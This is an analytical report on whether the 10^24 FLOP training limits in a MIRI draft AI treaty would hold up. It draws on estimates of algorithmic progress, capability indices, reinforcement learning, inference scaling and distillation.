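The calculation starts from L − E, the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss. The larger the gap, the more evidence each token gives a reader about whether a person or a model wrote the text. To reach odds of 100 to 1, an ideal reader needs ln 100, or about 4.6, units of evidence. At 10^24 FLOP the gap is about 0.23 per token, so 20 tokens would be enough. People are worse judges, and Epoch AI's median guess is that they need about 53 times as many tokens, which is about 1,070 tokens or 800 words.

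An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. For a model to keep up the imitation for that long, the gap would have to shrink to:

4.6 × 53 ÷ 5,600 ≈ 0.044

By the formula, this takes between 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP, at least ten thousand times the Strict Threshold.

The weakest input is the estimate that people need 53 times as many tokens as an ideal reader, which comes from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff. The poll's middle range runs from about 10 to 290. The same calculation gives slightly less than 10^24 FLOP with a factor of 290 and more than 10^33 FLOP with a factor of 10.

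Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound, because other methods might automate good reasoning with less compute than imitating human text requires. To allow for this, it moved its estimates closer to 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, by an amount that was also a judgement. For example, an estimate of 10^32 became 10^30.

Even a precise result would be of limited use to treaty drafters. A model can have an obviously artificial style and still find software flaws faster than any expert, so it could become dangerous long before it passed the test. Passing would also only mean that the model matched people, not that it surpassed them.

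### What models near the limit can do

Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one score, along with estimates of training compute. These are some of the scores from its May 2026 data:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 113 |
| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 116 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131 |
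| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | No estimate | 159 |

Microsoft's Phi-4, which is just inside the Strict Threshold, scores at least as well as the first version of GPT-4, which used 23 times as much compute. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so it's safest to treat the scores as equal. Phi-4 used nearly the same amount of compute as Llama 2-70B but scores 18 points higher. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scores 8 points higher than GPT-5. A limit of 10^24 FLOP therefore permits models of very different ability, depending on when and how developers train them.

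The strongest models below the limit may be better than Phi-4. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP and released it in August 2025. Epoch AI gives no index score for it, but OpenAI reported that it did about as well on common benchmarks as o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025 that scores 142 on the index. If the two models are also similar in wider use, a model trained with about half the permitted compute was about seven months behind a good commercial one.

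Benchmarks may overstate what small models can do. Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, but warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on text written by a bigger model, and the compute used to train that model isn't counted in Phi-4's total.

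The comparison is more worrying for models slightly above the limit. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with about four times the permitted compute and scores 8 points higher than GPT-4.5, which used 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2. A treaty limit of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24 would have allowed models close to the best of mid-2025.

There is less evidence about dangerous skills. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The copies still did worse than o3, a larger OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. This is reassuring about the Strict Threshold, because gpt-oss-120b was trained with five times the threshold's compute. But this was one company's test of its own model, using 2025 methods.

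In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The result shows that hacking skills soon reach open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It doesn't show whether 10^24 FLOP is enough to produce those skills, because the comparison covers open models of any size. Z.ai trained an earlier model, GLM-4.7, with 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI's May data has no compute estimate for the GLM-5 series.

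The record is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence because it concerns real models, but it can't cover methods that haven't been invented yet. In July 2023, Llama 2-70B would have been the best evidence of what a model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP could do, and a regulator who treated its score as typical of that much compute would have been wrong within 18 months.

### Are experiments the real bottleneck?

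Many people who doubt that a small run could produce superintelligence think the difficult part is finding the method. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run accounts for only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures are 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other work before the final run.

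This would make the MIRI draft safer than its limit on each run suggests. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, which buys 5 × 10^27 FLOP at MIRI's price of roughly $1 million per 10^24 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s performs about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so it would need ten thousand years to match that. It would need about 280 years to match even the computing that MiniMax's budget of $141 million buys.

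The comparison overstates the difficulty for a group that can learn from others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a lack of compute makes experiments harder for Chinese and open-model companies. Yet MiniMax's M2.5 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026, level with OpenAI's o3 of April 2025. MiniMax could study published methods and other companies' models, and a hidden group could do the same. Those methods and models would not help much in finding a learning algorithm that nobody else had found.

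Byrnes considers the objection that real-world experience might be another bottleneck, because a model might have to spend tens of thousands of hours controlling a robot and talking to people, and faster chips couldn't shorten that time. He thinks this very unlikely, because videos, books and virtual environments could supply most of what a model needs to learn. If the objection is right, a limit on FLOP matters less, because the time needed to gain experience would hold developers back anyway.

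### What limit each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Highest limit it supports (FLOP) | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | None on their own | They only rank models trained with the same methods |
| Lifetime estimate, using Carlsmith's range | Below 10^22 | Someone may find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as the brain |
| Lifetime estimate, as Cotra adjusted it | At least 10^24 | Methods stay as they were in 2020 |
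| Direct Approach | None | It gives an upper bound on the compute required |
| Record of existing models | About 5 × 10^26 | Methods stay as they were in 2025 |

The Strict Threshold includes a margin for improvements to existing methods, but not for an algorithm that learns like a brain. Lowering the limit to 10^22 FLOP would not reliably fix this, because Byrnes expects such an algorithm to need much less compute than a simulated brain. In his scenario, safety would depend more on the research ban than on the compute limit.

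## How quickly does a fixed compute limit lose its effect as methods improve?

If research on training methods continued at its recent pace, a fixed limit would lose most of its effect within about two to six years. Developers need less compute every year to reach a given capability, and the best-known estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. The MIRI draft therefore combines its limit of 10^24 FLOP with restrictions on research. Some experiments suggest that a compute limit would itself slow research, but one major discovery could still undo the limit's effect.

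### Catching up and moving the frontier

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It comes from better methods and better training data. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, a run of C FLOP after t years achieves as much as a larger run with the original methods:

effective compute = C × g^t

If methods improve by a factor of g = 3 each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after a treaty takes effect is equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the methods available at the start. With g = 20, it is equivalent to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, almost as much as the largest training runs of 2025. To hold capability constant, a treaty body would have to divide its limit by g^t after t years. After two years, the limit would be 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP for g = 3 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP for g = 20. The lower figure is a quarter of the Monitored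 Threshold, so the treaty would have to prohibit runs that the draft does not regulate at all.

Estimates of g differ partly because some researchers measure catching up and others measure moving the frontier. Catching up means using less compute to reach a capability that some model already has, while moving the frontier means reaching capabilities that no model has yet. Catching up is easier to measure because it only requires release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Measuring how far better methods have moved the frontier requires working out how well the old methods would have done with today's compute, and usually nobody has tried them with that much.

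Catching up with existing models is probably also faster than developing new abilities. Followers know that the goal is achievable, and they can copy the leader's methods or train on text that the leader's model has written. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models, so a small run that caught up with them would spread their abilities without adding new ones. Superintelligence would require new abilities, so using the rate of catching up to predict when the limit would fail at its main purpose would make that failure seem too near. The rate matters more for dangerous skills that only a few companies' closed models have when the treaty takes effect.

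### How researchers estimate the rate

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard test texts. They then took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let the effective number of parameters, N, and the effective amount of text, D, grow with the calendar year Y:

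N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates estimated from the data. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year (95 percent interval 1.8 to 6.3), which other writers usually round to 3.

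Progress was uneven. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use, in 2017. It alone cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by an estimated factor of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 46), equal to about two years of average progress.

Ho and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, so their estimate leaves out most of what post-training adds. They also couldn't tell whether models needed less text because methods had improved or because the text was of higher quality. Extrapolating their rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large. They warn that their work is not compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by using every modern innovation.

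*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), by a co-author of the MIRI draft, looks at newer models and finds much faster progress. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. These estimates include gains from post-training. For 2023 to 2025, the weighted mean is a reduction by a factor of about 60 per year, and the median is 16. Scher forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

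Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of about 40 per year. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the Strict Threshold. However, it costs more to run than the older model because it writes much longer answers.

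One critic thought that Scher's result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, two models whose developers had reputedly used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the calculation without them and got a weighted mean of 44 and an unchanged median of 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. But the critic's wider complaint, that the method is too unstable to support a precise figure, still stands. The separate lines imply yearly gains from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some are based on only two or three models.

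The critic also said the method may exaggerate progress, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and because newer models use more computation when they answer, so some of the compute saved in training is used at inference instead. Even so, the two estimates ended up close. Scher expected that matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release would take 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the original compute. The critic expected 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirteenth, and agreed that a factor of 3 per year is too low an estimate of how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

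An Epoch AI newsletter essay collects estimates of the factor by which better pre-training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year, and these range from 1.1 to 300. The essay's best guess, which also covers post-training, is 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Many of the estimates wrongly assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, and correcting for this might make the rate as much as nine times slower. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, although OpenAI used about the same compute for both. This simple comparison implies a lower yearly factor of 2 to 5.

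The essay also argues that better data may be the main cause of the gains. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a factor of 10 per year would make its methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two models' designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that. But developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully selected text, much of it generated by other models, and they spend billions of dollars on it. Training a small model to imitate a larger one can be especially efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance and took 3 percent of its training compute.

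### What the rates do to the draft's limits

The table assumes that each rate stays constant and applies at every scale.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Value of a 10^24 FLOP run after two years | One H100 does the work of 16 after | A 10^24 FLOP run is worth 5 × 10^26 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.5 years | 5.7 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 10^26 | 1.2 years | 2.7 years |
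| Scher, median | 16 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| Scher, forecast | 20 | 4 × 10^26 | 11 months | 2.1 years |
| Scher, weighted mean | 60 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 8 months | 1.5 years |

Better methods would weaken the limit on chips as well as the limit on training. Once they let one chip do the work of 16, the largest unmonitored cluster would need about six and a half weeks, instead of two years, to match a 10^24 FLOP run that used the original methods.

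The last column shows when a permitted run could match the largest runs of 2025. Because Scher's figures measure catching up, for them this is the time until small developers have roughly what large ones had in 2025, not until they can build something more capable. The uncertainty compounds, and after two years the two ends of Scher's interval differ by a factor of ten thousand. A schedule of automatic reductions in the treaty would almost certainly be much too strict or much too lax, so a technical body would have to keep measuring progress and adjust the limit.

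### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Measuring progress is hard even with good data. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes loss as a basis for shared safety standards. It covers 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data.

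Two days later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from 4 to 10, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

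If better methods caused the acceleration, a compute limit would weaken much faster than estimates from earlier years imply. More compute alone could hardly have caused it unless OpenAI increased compute very rapidly, because each tenfold increase lowers loss by less than the one before.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for the recent rate of progress. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pre-training problems, applied the accumulated improvements together, and used computing capacity it already had, so the recent rate would be a temporary burst. A compute limit would have blocked the larger training runs, but the better methods would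 still have been available for smaller ones.

The change might also be partly an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a new way of dividing text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the switch could have hidden some earlier progress and made the later fall look steeper. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

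The published series gives each model's loss and date but does not show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from methods. Suppose a new model has 1,000 times the effective compute of an old one. If the developer used 100 times as much compute and its methods were 10 times more efficient, a treaty that held compute constant would have prevented most of the gain. If the two factors were reversed, the treaty would have prevented much less, but the model's loss would be the same. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing each model's training compute.

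Broader measures of capability are less alarming. Neither Epoch AI's Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break in early 2026. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers suggested a reason in a preliminary note on 5 December. According to the note, models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason before answering, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. Both indices let models write at length.

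Anthropic's experience fits this explanation. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Large-scale reinforcement learning had made Anthropic's models much more capable but left loss almost unchanged. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and the companies used different test data. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have nearly the same pretraining loss, despite almost three years of large improvements between them. A treaty body that monitored only loss would have missed nearly all of that progress.

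### Why the draft also restricts research

The MIRI draft is designed to keep g close to 1. Article VIII restricts research on AI methods, and Article IV requires monitored training runs to use only methods on an approved list. The drafters concede, in a passage that Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes, that such a ban is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They still think it is necessary because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

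If the known margin is only the factor of 500 between the Strict Threshold and the largest runs of 2025, a treaty that has to last T years needs g^T to stay below 500, where g is the factor by which methods improve each year. For a 20-year treaty, methods could improve by no more than about 36 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, the restrictions would have to remove about 70 percent of progress if methods would otherwise improve threefold a year, and about 90 percent if they would otherwise improve twentyfold.

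For monitored runs, the approved list could come close to this, because inspectors see the code before training starts. Developers could still combine approved techniques in new ways, but the gains may be modest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a set of improvements that together made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

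Training data is a bigger gap. If Epoch AI is right that better data accounts for most of the gains, a list of permitted algorithms would not restrict the main cause of progress. The draft gives inspectors all the training data for runs above 10^22 FLOP, but they would need a rule for deciding when text is too good to permit. Many companies select documents, write exercises and check answers for other reasons. People could also use existing frontier models to write training text, which the draft's FLOP count apparently leaves out. The most obvious result would be small models that match the frontier models that wrote their training text. That is less dangerous than a new frontier, but it would give more capable models to people who can train them further.

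### Would a compute limit slow research by itself?

Forethought, a research organisation, thinks that a hard limit on training runs would work better than the drafters expect, and that the research ban is therefore less necessary. It bases this on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to find out which innovations had produced the measured gains.

In one study, researchers removed recent improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time, such as a better optimiser or a different way of encoding word order, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. For most of the improvements, the increase was less than a factor of 2. The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's compute advantage grew with scale, from a factor of about 8 in the smallest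 comparison to 29 at a lower loss and roughly 77 at the amounts of compute typical in 2017.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between parameters and training text | 3.7 |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6 |
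| Total | about 3,360 |

The gains in the first two rows depend on the scale of training, and they make up 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. Most of the apparently steady progress therefore came from two inventions that became more valuable as developers used more compute. Under a fixed limit, the advantage of known methods would stop growing.

The remaining progress looks slow. Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000 is about 6.5 times larger than this one. Even if the whole difference came from improvements that work equally well at any scale, they would total a factor of 17 over 11 years, or about 30 percent a year. At that pace, it would be 24 years before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match the largest runs of 2025. A compute limit could then remain effective for decades without any ban on research.

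There are good reasons to doubt such a slow rate. The models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the results for large models depend on a very long extrapolation. The researchers did not test better data, reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023. Forethought suspects that gains from reinforcement learning also depend on scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence. Phi-4's lead over the older Llama 2-70B shows that models just below the draft's limit have also improved quickly in practice. But Phi-4 was trained largely on text generated by a bigger model, and under the treaty developers would stop getting better models to generate such text.

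The average also doesn't reflect the possibility of another invention like the transformer. One that improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352 would use up most of the 500-fold margin at once. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that factor at 10^22 FLOP, and it would probably be even greater at 10^24. The limit might not keep researchers from finding such an invention, since the transformer's eightfold advantage was already visible at around 10^15 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in a few seconds.

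Other inventions are harder to recognise in small experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces a model's memory use. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, for which memory was hardly a constraint, and its value became clear only as models grew. A compute limit could keep researchers from recognising the value of such inventions.

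Josephson's team also tested three improvements that don't depend on scale on a 165-million-parameter model and found a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. Josephson concludes that hardware limits would slow progress but probably not stop it. DeepSeek had far less computing power than its American rivals, yet it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million on faster chips for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek benefited most from methods that work best at large scale, and its training run used three times the draft's limit.

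A mathematical model leads to a similar conclusion. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat compute for experiments as the main input to research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the methods, so effective compute is A times training compute. E is the compute used for experiments, λ determines how much additional experimental compute helps, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows by a constant percentage each year, A also grows by a constant percentage. If E stops growing, A keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

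The difference soon becomes large. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1 and methods are improving threefold a year when experimental compute stops growing. A then rises from 1 to about 3.2 after two years and 12 after ten, whereas continued threefold growth would have brought it to 9 after two years and 59,000 after ten.

Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take a person. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute grew exponentially. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's forecast of slower compute growth, agents that complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than if the earlier trend continued. The team tested part of the theory on two model families, Llama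 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a reasonable fit, but they don't consider this decisive. They estimate algorithmic progress at a factor of about 3.5 per year, close to the estimate of Ho and colleagues.

The result does not carry over directly to the MIRI draft, because a limit on the size of each run doesn't limit the number of runs. At the draft's prices, the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 would pay for half a million experiments of 10^22 FLOP, none of which would need approval for its size. To get the slowdown the model predicts, a treaty would also have to limit total research compute, or enforce the research ban well enough that nobody could use that compute for banned research.

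### When AI systems do the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck in research and labour is not. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI methods, which produce better AI systems, and so on without additional hardware. In an appendix they sketch a version in which labour also matters. If α is labour's share in research, the long-run growth rate of A is:

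(λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of labour]

A treaty that froze experimental compute would reduce the first term in the brackets to zero, but the second would remain. If, again only for illustration, λ/β is 1, α is one half, and the effective number of AI researchers grows tenfold a year, methods improve about 3.2-fold a year. Ho and colleagues measured roughly the same rate while experimental compute was still growing. Because AI researchers run on chips, a fixed stock of chips would limit their number until developers found ways to run each one on less compute.

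AI systems already do much of the work in AI research. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before they used AI. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. The two figures differ because writing code is only part of research, and useful discoveries don't necessarily increase in proportion to the amount of code.

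Whether this could become a self-sustaining loop depends on how much progress additional research effort produces. Under some of the estimates that Epoch AI reviews, but not others, each improvement would more than make up for the growing difficulty of the next. Many of these estimates assume that methods improve threefold a year. A higher rate would make such a loop more likely, but it would be less likely if AI researchers needed large training runs to find and use the best ideas. The net effect is unclear, according to the essay.

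A fixed limit would lose its effect within months if automated research led to runaway progress. Redwood Research guesses that the first year of fully automated research would bring a millionfold software gain. Spread evenly over the year, that gain would exhaust the 500-fold margin in about five and a half months.

The research restrictions would have to cover research done by AI models as well as by people. An owner with 16 undeclared H100s could use copies of an open model to design and run small experiments around the clock. Those chips could easily run the experiments that revealed the transformer's advantage.

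## Which gains in capability does a limit on training compute miss?

A count of training FLOP misses most of what a model gains after training, from longer reasoning, more copies working at once and better tools. It also misses what a small model learns from a larger one, unless the treaty counts the larger model's compute too. The count includes reinforcement learning, but each operation counts the same as one in pre-training, even if it adds more capability. These gaps matter most for existing models, because the MIRI draft would let people keep using them.

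### Reinforcement learning

The draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training restricts how much reinforcement learning a developer can add to an existing model. It is hard to judge how strict this limit is because few leading companies disclose how much compute they use for post-training. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek, which used about a fifth of R1's compute on post-training, was the only developer of reasoning models to publish details.

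The share of training compute used for post-training has probably risen since. At the growth rates that Epoch AI reported for the two stages, a developer that started with DeepSeek's split would use as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training within about four months. That growth can't last, because once reasoning training takes up most of the compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. Still, it is plausible that post-training takes up half or more of the training compute for the largest recent models.

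A fifth of the largest training runs of 2025 would be 10^26 FLOP, and half would be 2.5 × 10^26. The draft's limit is 1,000 to 2,500 times lower. It is also far stricter than other rules for further training, though these have milder consequences:

| Rule | Limit on further training | For Llama 3.1 405B (FLOP) | For Phi-4 (FLOP) | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | A third of the original compute | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Whoever modified the model generally takes on a developer's duties |
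| Pistillo and Villalobos | 15 percent of the original compute | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 | The further training counts towards the model's total |
| MIRI draft | 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 | 10^23 | Prohibited |

The EU's one-third rule creates a presumption that the model has changed significantly, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If the company modifying a model can't find out or estimate the original compute, it can use default values (Slaughter and May, *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

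The 15 percent rule comes from Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They looked for the smallest amount of further training that reliably makes a model better. In the data of Hoffmann and colleagues, test loss varies by about 1 percent by chance, so only an improvement of about 2 percent is clearly real. By the scaling law, this takes 14.4 percent more compute:

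0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The calculation treats fine-tuning as additional pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention an exception, a training method called UL2R that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the MIRI limit is about 0.26 percent of the original compute, within that range. Reasoning training is another likely exception, since Epoch AI found that it often adds more capability per unit of compute than other kinds of post-training. A limit of 10^23 FLOP therefore prevents developers from repeating what the leading companies do, but it may still allow a substantial improvement.

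A treaty could correct for this by giving each reinforcement learning operation more weight in the count. But the right weight would depend on the task and the model, and would change as methods improved. A separate, lower limit for reinforcement learning would be cruder but easier to apply.

Either solution requires a clear boundary between the stages of training, which the draft lacks. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as part of pre-training if it happens before the model is adapted to particular tasks. The developer of a new model could therefore use most of the permitted 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning before that adaptation, but only 10^23 FLOP after it. Erben and colleagues warn that developers increasingly mix the stages, and that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

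### Longer reasoning and more copies

A model's operator can often get better results by using more computation for each answer. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts from which the operator picks the best. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so neither adds to its training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model using 100 to 1,000 times its usual inference compute can perform like one with about 100 times its training compute. For most abilities, the gains then level off. They continue in mathematics and programming, where software can often check an answer. In these fields, using 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can match a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. On one mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute.

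At the less favourable end of the general estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 by using 1,000 times as much inference. If both models have 20 training tokens per parameter, the smaller has about 91 billion parameters and the larger about 910 billion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes:

- 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP with the smaller model
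- 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP with the larger model
- 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP with the smaller model and 1,000 times its usual inference

The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored has 16 H100s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips would need about 29 seconds to produce the last of these answers, so they could produce about 3,000 a day.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the cost might deter developers from relying on this. It depends on how many answers they need. The smaller model saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training but uses about 1.8 × 10^17 more for each answer, so the larger one uses less in total only after:

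9.9 × 10^25 ÷ (1.8 × 10^17) ≈ 550 million answers

A company with millions of customers would soon pass that number, but a laboratory that wanted good answers to a few thousand research questions never would. Cost therefore protects a treaty least against the small, secretive projects that most worry its drafters.

The exchange rate is uncertain because it rests mainly on estimates from 2023, before reasoning models became common. Current models already write long chains of reasoning by default, so they already have part of the gain, and another thousandfold increase would probably bring less. The calculation also assumes that the operator can recognise the best attempt, which is much harder for a business plan than for a proof.

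More inference compute can also run more copies of a model. Even at 10 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s could run about 170 copies of the 91-billion-parameter model, each producing 50 tokens a second. The copies could work on different parts of a large project at the same time. Running more copies would help little if each step of the project depended on the one before, or if no copy could do the hardest part.

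Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually high inference compute into its training equivalent and add it to the model's total. This might work for a reporting law, which could require a company to disclose how it normally runs its product. It makes little sense in a treaty that prohibits training runs, because a legal model would become illegal when its user let it think for longer. Inspectors would also have to watch how people used hundreds of models. A treaty meant to limit inference would do better to limit the speed of the hardware, as *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre propose.

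### Distillation and generated text

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos report reductions ranging from 60 percent in one experiment to a factor of 50 in another, and they use a factor of ten as a working figure. This figure is rough, partly because some of their examples compare model sizes instead of training compute.

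A student model usually performs somewhat worse than its teacher, but related techniques can help it surpass the teacher. In "kickstarting", a new model first learns from a trained one, then continues training without it. In one experiment with game-playing agents, the kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, and its final performance was 42 percent higher. In other work, reusing earlier agents cut the compute needed to match them by a factor of 10 to 15, and the compute needed to surpass them by a factor of 2 to 5. Model reuse therefore mainly spreads existing abilities, but it can also reduce the compute needed to develop new ones.

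In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Nobody can tell from the companies' own training runs how much they gained from it. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, some of the ability of Chinese models trained with a few times 10^24 FLOP came from much larger American training runs.

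Distillation affects how to read the drafters' comparison of their threshold with DeepSeek-V3. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that DeepSeek made V3 partly by distilling its reasoning model R1, and that the widely quoted $6 million training budget for V3 leaves out R1. A developer without a good teacher model would probably have needed more compute for the same result. Under the treaty, though, developers could easily find good teachers, since existing models would remain available.

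Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training compute toward the new model's total, because otherwise a developer could make a project appear to use much less compute than it did. This is sensible for a reporting law. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, however, nobody could train any model on the outputs of a teacher above the limit. If a hobbyist trained a tiny model on a few thousand chatbot answers, her total would be perhaps 10^25 FLOP or more, and under the MIRI draft she would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

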